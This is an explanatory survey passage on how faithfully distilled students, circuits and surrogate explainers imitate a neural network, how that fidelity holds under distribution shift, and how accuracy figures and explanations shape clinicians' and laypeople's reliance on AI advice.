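Stanton and colleagues found that the most faithful student was often not the most accurate. Students with the same design as their teacher sometimes outperformed it, which is possible only if they don't copy it exactly. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues, 2025) qualifies this result by varying the amount of training data. With 10% of CIFAR-100, students trained on labels reached 35% accuracy and students trained on a teacher's outputs reached 61%. With all the data, the figures were 74% and 77%. Across datasets and amounts of data, students that gained more from distillation also tended to agree more with their teachers, though fidelity never reached 100%.

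The link is weaker for language models. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) tested students with 0.5 to 7 billion weights on 19 tasks. On one set of arithmetic problems, agreement with the teacher's final answers reached 94.5% but correlated negatively (−0.63) with the students' results. They also measured how closely the students' written reasoning resembled the teacher's, and on arithmetic this resemblance was not significantly related to the students' results. Judging by the wording, a student can therefore give the teacher's answers without following its steps.

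Distilled models can also copy errors specific to the network they imitate. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider use networks to identify which particle produced a spray of other particles, called a jet. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) trained five small "student" networks on the outputs of six larger "teachers". The students reproduced even mistakes that only their own teacher made. Accuracy alone can't explain these shared mistakes, so they are better evidence of imitation than high overall agreement. One student with 2,000 weights performed as well as ParT, a published network with 2.1 million. But the students also learned from the true labels, so their performance doesn't show how closely they imitate their teachers.

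An image generator (the student) trained to imitate another (the teacher) can copy it more closely than the training requires. *Why Are DMD Students Lazy?* (2026) studies students that turn random noise into pictures. They are trained only to produce the same overall range of pictures as the teacher, but they tend to turn each piece of noise into nearly the same picture as the teacher does.

Language models and agents produce more than a single label, so the evaluator has to decide which part of their behaviour the imitator should match. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) measures fidelity on complete responses, because agreement on the next token is only a local comparison. *Agent trajectories as programs* (2026) compares a student coding agent with its teacher, the Claude model whose work it was trained on. The student used all of the teacher's types of action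 but shared only about 20% of its more detailed patterns of tool use, whether the student's attempt succeeded (20.4%) or failed (19.3%). *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) notes that researchers have no general standard for reporting such differences.

If the model being imitated (the teacher) samples its answers, it can answer the same input differently on different runs. *Staged Semantic Distillation* (2026) therefore measures how often the imitator matches the teacher's recorded decisions, and divides this by how often the teacher matches them when it runs again on the same inputs. Suppose the teacher is a language model that answers "pneumonia" to a question 90% of the time and "healthy" 10% of the time. A second run matches the recorded answer with probability 0.9² + 0.1², or 82%. An imitator that always answers "pneumonia" matches 90% of the recorded answers,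 so its ratio is 0.90/0.82, or about 1.10. An imitator can therefore score above 1 by giving only the teacher's most common answer, even though it never reproduces the 10% of cases in which the teacher answers "healthy".

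## Whether the imitation holds on new data

An imitator can match a network closely on one hospital's images and poorly on another's. Suppose the evaluator gives the decision tree a few more leaves, which raises its fidelity to the X-ray network from 94% to 96% on the first hospital's 1,000 labelled images. The evaluator then compares the two models' outputs on the second hospital's 1,000 images, which requires no diagnoses, and finds that they agree on only 81%.

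### Why fidelity depends on the images

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* states that explanations that fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on unseen data. For example, x and x² are equal at 0 and at 1, but at 3 they are 3 and 9. The tree uses 12 measurements of each X-ray. If each could only be high or low, there would be 4,096 possible combinations. If the home images included 500 of these, 2^3,596 different yes-or-no rules would agree on every home image.

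A fidelity figure is therefore incomplete without a statement of which inputs it applies to. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) points out that these may differ from the inputs used to fit the imitator.

Fidelity can fall even if the second hospital has no new kinds of image. Suppose the tree imitates the network badly on unusually dark X-rays, which are rare at the first hospital and common at the second:

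| Images | First hospital | Tree agrees | Second hospital | Tree agrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal exposure | 960 | 936 | 560 | 546 |
| Unusually dark | 40 | 24 | 440 | 264 |
| Total | 1,000 | 960 | 1,000 | 810 |

At both hospitals, the tree agrees with the network on 97.5% of normal images and 60% of dark ones. Overall agreement falls from 96% to 81% at the second hospital only because a larger share of its images are dark. The tree's rules still describe the network on normal images there, but on dark ones they do little better than random guessing, which would agree 50% of the time. The evaluator could have found this weakness earlier by measuring fidelity separately on the 40 dark images from the home hospital.

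If no input is more than w times as likely at the new source as at the original one, the rate of disagreement can grow by at most a factor of w. Dark images are 11 times as common at the second hospital as at the first. If they otherwise resemble the first hospital's dark images, the 4% disagreement could have risen to at most 44%. This limit doesn't cover images of a kind that never occurs at the first hospital, on which the two models could disagree every time.

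### Comparing errors on each shifted set

The evaluator should measure fidelity separately on each set of altered images and at each new hospital. Where labels exist, the evaluator should also compare the two models' errors. On the 200 images that the radiologist labelled at the second hospital, suppose the results are:

| | Tree right | Tree wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network right | 122 | 20 | 142 |
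| Network wrong | 18 | 40 | 58 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

At the new hospital, the network is 71% accurate and the tree 70%, but they give different diagnoses for 38 patients. If the tree was 88% accurate at the original hospital, it repeated 90 of the network's 100 errors there. At the new hospital it repeats 40 of 58. Error consistency, which corrects for the agreement expected from the two accuracies, falls from 0.80 to 0.54. The tree reproduces a smaller share of the network's errors at the new hospital, where the network errs more often.

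The evaluator can then fit a new tree to the network's outputs on 500 of the second hospital's images and test it on the other 500. If the new tree reaches, say, 93% fidelity, a short set of rules can still describe the network on these images, but the old tree had the wrong rules. If the new tree also fails, the evaluator can look for the cause with the checks used for any failed imitation.

A network can also get worse on new data without any loss of fidelity. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, trained a linear model to imitate a network that predicts Californian house prices. Both learned only from the middle 80% of the income range. Eshbaugh measured fidelity by

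$$\lambda = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

which is 1 if the imitator g reproduces the network f exactly. The errors in the table are root mean squared errors against the true prices.

| Incomes | λ | Network's error | Imitator's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle 80% | about 0.65 | 0.519 | 0.718 |
| Lowest 10% | 0.289 | 0.548 | 0.676 |
| Highest 10% | about 0.65 | 0.927 | 0.841 |

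At the highest incomes, fidelity was about the same as in the middle range, but the network's error had risen so much that its imitator was more accurate. Fidelity alone would not have revealed this. At the lowest incomes, fidelity fell sharply although the network's error hardly changed. Eshbaugh attributes the fall to nonlinear behaviour, but λ would also be low if the network's predictions varied less among low-income homes, because it divides by the variance of those predictions.

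### Simplified transformers on nested brackets

The clearest experiment on whether imitators stay faithful when the data shifts used imitators made by simplifying part of a network. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) trained small two-layer transformers on strings with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. The network had to predict closing brackets, such as ")" after "([{}]". The first layer computed how deeply each position was nested, and the second used this to attend to the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

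For each position, an attention layer computes two lists of numbers, a query and a key. A position attends most to those positions whose keys give the highest dot product with its query. The team simplified this step in the second layer in three ways and left the rest of the network unchanged:

- Projection keeps only the few directions in which the keys and queries vary most across 1,000 training strings.
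- Clustering sorts the keys and queries from those strings into groups and replaces each key or query with the centre of the nearest group.
- Hard attention gives all the attention to the single highest-scoring position instead of spreading it over several.

They then compared each simplified network with the original on three kinds of test string:

| Test strings | Original network's accuracy | Projection and clustering | Hard attention |
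|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar patterns, different bracket types | 100% | Close match | Close match |
| New patterns | Almost 100% | Worse match, too many errors | Close match |
| Deeper nesting than in training | About 75% | Worse match, too many errors | Worse match, slightly too few errors |

Projection onto only four dimensions preserved nearly 100% of the network's predictions on familiar patterns. On new patterns, the projected version's predictions differed considerably from those of the network, which was still almost always right. An evaluator who trusted the projected version would have underestimated how well the network generalises. One who trusted the version with hard attention would have overestimated how well the network generalises to deeply nested strings.

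Projection can work on the training data and still fail on new data. Suppose a training string has a query of (2, 1) and two keys, (3, 0.1) and (1, 0.2). Their scores are 6.1 and 2.2, or 6 and 2 without the second coordinate, so the first key scores higher either way. If a new string has the same query but keys of (3, 0) and (2.9, 1), the full scores are 6 and 6.8. Without the second coordinate they are 6 and 5.8, so the wrong key scores higher. The second coordinate looks dispensable because it varies little in training, but it determines which key scores higher in the new string.

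Hard attention fails in the opposite direction. Suppose the original network gives 40% of its attention to the correct opening bracket and 30% to each of two others that point to the same wrong answer. It may then give that answer, while the simplified network attends only to the correct bracket. Friedman and colleagues found that the original network did make errors on deep strings while attending most to the correct position, because too much of its attention went elsewhere.

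The simplified networks also predicted the original's errors imperfectly. At shallow depths, a version with eight dimensions made the same kind of mistake as the original, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low. Beyond depth ten, the two behaved differently, and the simplified version did badly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded.

The team repeated the projection test on a more practical task, predicting the next character of code. They trained four-layer transformers on Java functions, simplified one attention head at a time, and measured how often the prediction stayed the same when the original was right. This fidelity was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go (p ≤ 0.005). It did not fall on Java functions with deeper bracket nesting than in training, perhaps because other features of human-written code also help to predict the brackets.

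The gap between languages was largest for closing brackets and for names that appeared earlier in the function. One head seemed to copy these names. When the team reduced it from 64 dimensions to 16, fidelity on repeated names was 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the other languages. The gap was smaller for whitespace and common keywords, probably because nearby text is often enough to predict them.

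Including shifted examples when choosing the directions or clusters might reduce these gaps. But Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can matter for generalisation and still account for little of the variation, and projection would discard such a feature anyway. They tested only small models and simplified one component at a time, so the size of the effect in large networks was unknown.

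### Circuits in larger models

A circuit with the rest of the network disabled is also an imitator, and newer work has tested such circuits in larger models. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, used three language models, the largest with 8 billion weights. They scored a circuit C of a model G by

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(G)-m(\varnothing)}$$

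where m measures how strongly the right answer is favoured over a wrong one, and ∅ is the model with the circuit's parts disabled. A score of 1 means that the circuit favours the right answer as strongly as the whole model does.

In one task, the model reads which object is in which box and names the object in a given box. A circuit extracted from questions about the first object scored 0.93 on such questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. In 136 comparisons between two variants of the same task, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant in 43, only one circuit did in 86, and neither did in 7.

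A high score also doesn't show that the model uses a single mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from a mix of addition problems and box questions, and it scored 0.92 on the addition problems and 0.70 on the box questions. Yet the circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on box questions. They recommend grouping examples by which connections matter for them, then extracting a circuit for each group. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) adds that ranking circuits by faithfulness can put them in the wrong order. In one set of wrongly ranked pairs, the more faithful circuit performed an average of 11.75 percentage points worse than the other on held-out data.

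### Guarantees for a region of inputs

For small networks, a verification program can prove that a circuit stays close to the full network. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, place the circuit and the network side by side, give both the same input, and ask the program to show that

$$\lVert f_C(z)-f_G(z)\rVert \le \delta$$

for every input z within a chosen distance of the test images. If no class score differs by more than δ, the two models must give the same answer wherever the network's top score leads by more than 2δ. In their tests on small vision models, circuits found by sampling lost their match with the network after even tiny changes to the input.

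The guarantee covers small changes to known images, much like certified robustness, and the second hospital's images are far outside that range. The circuits that Anani and colleagues stabilised against changes in the example images were more accurate on several shifted image sets, but accuracy does not measure fidelity to the network. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen to be hard, the full network was right on 7% of images and the stabilised circuits on 94%. At most, both could be right on 7% and both wrong on 6%, so their answers could match on no more than 13%. The circuits may have isolated useful features, but they reproduce the network's failures very poorly. Each circuit was also tested only on images of its own class, so a bias towards that class would raise its score.

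### Whether a model of orbits follows Newton's law

A simple theory can match a model's predictions on one task and fail to describe it on another. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million sequences of simulated planetary orbits. Its position predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws generated the orbits, so a simulator based on them would imitate those predictions very closely. The team tested whether the match would survive new tasks:

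1. Create a small dataset whose outputs depend only on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which Newtonian mechanics treats as the system's state.
2. Train a copy of the network further on this dataset and record its predictions for other orbits.
3. Repeat with 100 such datasets.
4. Check whether orbits in similar states receive similar predictions, as they do from a comparison model that sees the true state.

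They often did not. The network also gave similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

The researchers then trained the network to predict the strength of gravity, which Newton's law gives as

$$F \propto \frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

for masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r. They used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. It returned five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), and three of the five did not include distance at all. When the team applied the same procedure to a simple model that used the true state, it recovered Newton's law every time.

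The failure to find Newton's law is stronger evidence than the particular formulas. The five formulas show that the team found no single short formula that imitates the network across the samples. They don't establish that the network contains five laws, because symbolic regression returns its best candidate even when no short formula fits well.

Networks trained on the board game Othello hinted at what such models learn instead. Their top predictions were almost always legal moves, but when Vafa and colleagues trained them further to reconstruct the board, they often produced a wrong board with exactly the right set of legal moves. Knowing the legal moves is enough for the original task but not for every question about the board. However, the team's scores did not always match how well a network learned another task. An untrained transformer scored higher than the pretrained one at telling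 different boards apart (0.843 against 0.624), yet the pretrained one was much better at learning which colour had more pieces (95.6% against 75.4%).

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) replied in *From Kepler to Newton* that the orbit model's design was partly responsible. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins whose representations were unrelated at the start of training, so it had to learn which positions were close together. In the released model, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. This imprecision makes it hard to compute distances and therefore gravity.

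Liu and colleagues gave new transformers continuous coordinates and added noise during training to keep small errors from building up. What these networks encoded depended on how many past positions they could use:

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |

The network seems to fit an ellipse and continue it when given 100 positions, but to compute the gravitational force when given only two. The longer context gave more accurate long-range predictions, so choosing a network by its accuracy on ordinary orbits would favour one that fits ellipses. Continuing the old ellipse would no longer work if a passing star disturbed a planet halfway through its orbit.

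The reply shows that the failure is not inevitable for transformers, but it doesn't overturn the original result. Liu and colleagues used probes, which show what a network encodes, and did not repeat the test of how it adapts to new tasks. They speculate that force-based networks generalise better to unfamiliar situations.

### Language models trained to imitate stronger ones

Models trained to imitate a language model can copy the style of its answers on a far wider range of prompts than the content. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained models with 1.5 to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. On 255 new prompts, crowd workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

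The results were different on tests of knowledge. The table shows scores on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. "Broad imitation" used a large mixture of public conversations with ChatGPT, and "targeted imitation" used about 6,000 examples written to resemble the test questions.

| Model | No imitation | Broad imitation | Targeted imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 17 | 10 | 22 |
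| 13 billion weights | 20 | 15 | 27 |
| ChatGPT | 31 | – | – |

Broad imitation made the models worse at these questions, while targeted imitation closed much of the gap. More broad data mainly improved the match in style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the imitator also did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% rate at which ChatGPT used a list again in a second answer. The share of the imitator's answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. Raters without expert knowledge or much time could easily miss the factual errors in such answers. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that starting from a more capable model helped much more than adding imitation data.

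Later work has made distillation more effective, though its benefits outside the training data still depend on the teacher and the data. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) used distillation during pretraining, when a model learns most of what it knows, instead of afterwards. This made the model up to 8.9% better at predicting text from new sources, compared with 4.3% for text like the training data. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained only on maths improved from 38.9 to 54.4 on a science test but fell from 26.3 to 25.9 on a test of following instructions. The paper's modified method raised both scores, to 56.5 and 27.0.

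*On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (2026) found that students trained on a narrow set of maths problems could score lower on other tests than they had before distillation, even with a strong teacher. When 10% broader data was added, a student with 8 billion weights improved on all five tests. It also matched its 32-billion-weight teacher on the 2024 and 2025 AIME maths competitions, counting a problem as solved if any of eight attempts was right. A stronger teacher isn't always better. In *SOD* (2026), a student with 0.6 billion weights did worse under ordinary distillation from a teacher with 14 billion weights than from one with 4 billion.

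These results show more about the student's ability than about its fidelity to the teacher, because a student can match its teacher's score while solving different problems. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* therefore argues that a retained score is not enough to show that distillation has succeeded.

Two models can also give the same answers but base them on different parts of the input. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examined whether researchers can study an open language model in place of a closed one. Across four classification benchmarks, models with similar predictions and representations could differ sharply in which parts of the input caused a prediction. An evaluator who uses one model as a stand-in for another should therefore change parts of the input and check that both models respond in the same way.

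## What the results do to users' trust

An evaluation helps patients only if it changes how people use the network. Suppose a clinician who reads X-rays at both hospitals is right on 80% of them, and sees the target network's answer before making a diagnosis. The network is right on 90% of images at the first hospital but on only 71% at the second, judging by the radiologist's labels there.

### Trust, trustworthiness and appropriate reliance

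Trust is a person's willingness to depend on the network, and the network is trustworthy if it deserves that trust. Clinicians may trust a bad network or distrust a good one. Appropriate reliance means following the network's correct outputs and overruling its incorrect ones.

Users' ratings of their trust in a system are the easiest measure of trust to collect, but they can change for reasons unrelated to the system's performance. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020), participants who corrected an image-detection system rated it less trustworthy than participants who made no corrections (p < 0.01). Changes in the system's accuracy had no significant effect on these ratings.

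Researchers can also observe how far people move towards the advice they receive. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, use a measure called weight of advice:

$$\frac{|u_2-u_1|}{|m-u_1|}$$

Here $u_1$ is a person's first estimate, $m$ is the model's prediction and $u_2$ is the person's final estimate. If someone first values an apartment at $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million, their weight of advice is 0.5.

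A high weight is good only if the advice is good, so researchers also measure joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right. It depends on how the person's errors overlap with the network's. Suppose the clinician and the network compare as follows:

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 73% | 59% |
| Only the network right | 17% | 12% |
| Only the clinician right | 7% | 21% |
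| Both wrong | 3% | 8% |

If the clinician reconsiders only when the two disagree, the network changes the clinician's accuracy by

$$\Delta = r\,a - w\,b$$

where a is the share of images on which only the network is right and b the share on which only the clinician is right. The clinician switches to the network's answer on a share r of the first group and a share w of the second.

A clinician who always follows the network gains 10 percentage points of accuracy at the first hospital and loses 9 at the second. One who switches to the network's answer in 80% of disagreements, regardless of who is right, gains 8 points at the first (reaching 88% accuracy) and loses 7.2 at the second (falling to 72.8%). To gain anything at the second hospital, the clinician has to accept right advice more than 1.75 times as readily as wrong advice. Accepting 70% of right advice and 20% of wrong advice when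 they disagree would raise accuracy there to 84.2%, higher than the clinician or the network could achieve alone.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) uses as its baseline the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the AI. This baseline is 90% accuracy at the first hospital and 80% at the second. By this standard, the clinician who reaches 88% at the first hospital still relies on the network too little, despite being more accurate with it than without it.

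### Explanations that exposed bad classifiers

LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input, did well in an early test of whether explanations help people recognise a bad classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier on 20 photographs to tell wolves from huskies. They chose the photographs so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image, whatever the animal looked like.

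Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten of the classifier's answers, eight of them right. In the other two, it had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They answered the same questions again after seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the parts of each picture that had influenced the answer.

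| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so a second look may account for part of the change. The flaw was also easy to recognise, because anyone can see that snow is not part of a wolf. A highlighted area of lung in an X-ray might look sensible even if the network was responding to something irrelevant there.

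A second experiment tested whether people could tell which of two classifiers would generalise better. One was the classifier that separates messages about atheism from messages about Christianity, and the other was a cleaned version, trained after the team had removed many of the misleading words. The original scored higher on the test set (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on web pages about the same two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%), so choosing by test accuracy would have picked the wrong one. Crowd workers with no training in machine learning saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, and most picked the cleaned version.

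Other crowd workers improved the original classifier by marking words that it should ignore. After three rounds, which took under 11 minutes of a person's time in total, the retrained classifiers were much more accurate on the web pages. The workers never saw those pages, so their general knowledge of the subject was enough to identify words that wouldn't generalise.

### A faithful imitator that hid a bias

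Explanations can also lead users to trust a bad model. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant a model should use to advise judges on bail. The students most often rejected race and gender, and most often wanted previous jail time and previous failures to appear in court.

The researchers then built a model that did the opposite, using race and gender and ignoring the two facts the students wanted. It was 83% accurate. They built three sets of if-then rules that imitated it. Each of 41 students saw either the model's own rules or one of the imitators, with its fidelity, and said whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

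| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail and court record | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Used | Not used | 100% | 9.1% |
| First imitator | Not used | Not used | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second imitator | Used | Used | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third imitator | Not used | Used | 98.2% | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the percentages are rough, but chance is very unlikely to explain the difference between 9.1% and 88%. Fidelity had little to do with the students' decisions. Trust was almost zero with the most faithful imitator and 70% with the least faithful. The students' written reasons confirm that they mainly looked for race and gender. The researchers had also warned them that the rules described correlations rather than causes.

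Such an imitator is possible because it can use other facts in place of the missing ones, just as a decision tree can use the metal token in place of the scanner type.

Lakkaraju and Bastani's proof also covers imperfect stand-ins. Let L be the share of inputs on which two models disagree, B the original model, E its best imitator and $E_+$ an imitator that leaves out the forbidden inputs. Then

$$L(E_+,B) \le L(E,B) + 2\varepsilon_R + \varepsilon_A$$

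Here $\varepsilon_R$ is how often B disagrees with the closest model that doesn't use the forbidden inputs, and $\varepsilon_A$ is the fidelity lost when the simple rules that imitate that model can't use those inputs either.

Suppose the best decision tree disagrees with the X-ray network on 4% of the first hospital's images, $\varepsilon_R$ is 2% and $\varepsilon_A$ is 1%. Then a tree that never mentions the scanner can have a fidelity of at least 91%. Radiologists might approve of the tree's rules even though swapping the scanner information inside the network changed some of the diagnoses.

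The researchers let six other students question the model through an interactive tool, for example by asking how its predictions differed by race. Only one trusted the model. The group is too small for a firm conclusion, but a user who suspects a particular shortcut should be able to ask about it instead of seeing only the rules that someone else selected.

### Stated accuracy and experience

Many users see an accuracy figure before they see any explanation. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) reports randomised experiments that varied the accuracy laypeople were told and the accuracy they observed. The experiments measured trust by ratings and by how often people changed their answers to match the model's. Both kinds of accuracy affected trust, and the effect of the stated accuracy could depend on the accuracy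 people then observed.

Clinicians at the second hospital might therefore learn from experience that the 90% figure is misleading there, but only if they find out which diagnoses were wrong. They may never find out if the patient recovers or moves to another hospital.

Stating a model's accuracy can raise users' trust even when the figure should lower it. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018) tested this on the detection of deceptive texts. People trusted the model's predictions more when they saw a stated accuracy, even one of 50%, than when they saw none. Explaining the figure as a frequency reduced this effect, and a stated accuracy of 50% then had almost no effect on trust.

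*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) used familiar analogies to explain a system's accuracy. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but they did not necessarily improve people's reliance on the system or the accuracy of the decisions they made with it.

Users seem to notice a model's errors more readily than an unfaithful explanation. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) compared classifiers with accuracies of 97%, 76% and 3%, with explanations of varying fidelity. Users trusted a more accurate classifier more than a less accurate one, whatever explanations came with either. For the most accurate classifier, average self-reported trust was 2.7 with both high-fidelity and low-fidelity explanations. Because users may not notice when fidelity is low, the evaluator has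 to measure it.

### Whether seeing a model's workings helps people catch errors

One remedy for misleading imitators is to use a model simple enough for people to see how it works. Poursabzi-Sangdeh's team tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two or eight features, and only some people saw its weights. Everyone saw the same apartments and the same predictions, so only the presentation of the model could explain differences between the groups.

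In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights (p = 0.5). On ordinary apartments, they would have done better by following the model exactly.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a large error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overvalued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights corrected this error less than people who didn't (p = 0.003). People who saw the weights also made worse final estimates for a one-bedroom apartment with two bathrooms. For that apartment, people who had no model did better than those who had one.

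The second experiment, with 750 new people and prices closer to the US average, gave much the same results. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned of the model. Weight of advice hardly differed between the simplest visible model and the most complex hidden one, but people who saw the weights corrected the errors better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note flagged the unusual apartments, and the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared.

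According to the team, the extra detail distracted people from the apartment itself. This suggests that clinicians should record their own diagnosis before they see the network's, and that the software should flag X-rays that differ from the network's training images. But radiologists have far more training in reading X-rays than these participants had in valuing apartments, so the hospital should test both measures on its own staff.

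The experiments also show why confidence ratings can't replace measures of behaviour. In the first experiment, people reported slightly more confidence in the simple visible model than in the complex hidden one (0.25 points on a five-point scale), but they followed both equally closely. The difference in ratings was no longer significant in the second experiment.

### Explanations that raise acceptance of right and wrong advice

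Many studies had found that explanations make joint decisions more accurate. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that the AI in those studies was usually much more accurate than the people, and would have done better still on its own:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting deceptive reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
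| Predicting income category | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging nutrition | 46% | 75% | 74% |

In such a case, a far exceeds b, so anything that makes people accept more advice raises their accuracy, even if it doesn't help them tell good advice from bad.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some saw only the AI's answer and confidence, while others also saw an explanation from either the AI or an expert. The explanation highlighted influential words in the reviews and was a short written argument for the logic questions.

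People working with the AI were more accurate in every condition than people or the AI alone. But explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the AI's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so there was little net change.

The formula for joint accuracy explains this result. When a person and an AI are equally accurate, a equals b, so equal increases in r and w cancel out. At the two hospitals, a and b differ. If explanations made the clinician 10 percentage points more likely to accept both right and wrong advice, accuracy would rise by 1 point at the first hospital and fall by 0.9 points at the second. A study at the first hospital could therefore find that explanations help, even though they would do harm at the second.

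In a pilot study with 150 people, highlighting the words for both possible answers encouraged less over-reliance than highlighting only those for the AI's answer. The team then tried an adaptive version, which always explained the AI's answer and added an explanation of the alternative when the AI's confidence was low. This version showed signs of moving people's agreement with the AI in the right direction, but it did not make their decisions significantly more accurate than other explanations did.

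### What language models know and what users think they know

Language models usually explain their answers in fluent prose, which can make it hard for users to judge how reliable those answers are. One way to measure the problem is to compare two calibration errors, one for the model's confidence and one for the user's confidence in the model. The usual calculation sorts the answers into groups by confidence and computes

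$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_g \frac{n_g}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_g-\mathrm{conf}_g\bigr|$$

where group g has $n_g$ of the n answers, $\mathrm{acc}_g$ is the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_g$ is the average confidence. If clinicians at the second hospital are 90% confident in every answer, their error is 19 points. If the network is 80% confident in every answer, its own error is 9 points, and the gap between the two is 10.

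*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) compared users' confidence in the answers of three language models with the models' own confidence. Users' confidence was generally less well calibrated and worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The gaps narrowed for all three models when the researchers matched the type of explanation to the model's internal confidence, although users' calibration error generally remained higher than the model's.

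Confidence can be useless even when ECE is zero. A clinician who is 71% confident in every answer the network gives at the second hospital, where it is right 71% of the time, has no calibration error but cannot tell which answers to check.

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that the usual calibration scores, which come from classification, also miss many failures of language models. When asked for a random number between 1 and 10, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, may answer 7 more than 60% of the time. No single answer is wrong, but 7 should come up only about 10% of the time. The problem is particularly clear in agents, which repeatedly decide whether to act, gather more evidence, check their results or ask for help. A user who trusts an agent with a task depends on all of those decisions, and a score for its final answers doesn't measure them separately.

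### Numerical trust scores

Some researchers try to summarise a network's trustworthiness in a single number. One approach uses the network's representations to find the k labelled home images closest to each new X-ray, then computes the share whose label matches the network's prediction. If the network predicts pneumonia and 18 of the 20 nearest home images are labelled pneumonia, the score is 0.9.

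This score can flag an X-ray that falls among images of the other class. But the nearest images may be far away, so the evaluator should report their distance too. Any shortcut in the representation also affects the score. If the network places portable images close together and most of those at the first hospital show pneumonia, the score can be high even when the network wrongly diagnoses pneumonia from a healthy patient's portable image.

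Wong and colleagues proposed a different score in 2020, which rewards confidence in right answers and penalises confidence in wrong ones. For an answer with confidence C, it is

$$Q=\begin{cases}C^{\alpha} & \text{if the answer is right}\\(1-C)^{\beta} & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

where α and β set the strength of the reward and the penalty. Averaging Q over the test images gives an overall score for the network.

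A higher average doesn't always mean that the network's confidence is more useful. Suppose α and β are both 1, and the X-ray network is right on 90% of home images and 90% confident in every answer, so it is perfectly calibrated. Its score is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.82. If it gave the same answers with 100% confidence, its score would rise to 0.90, although its confidence would now be misleading. A buyer who compared networks by this score could choose the overconfident one.

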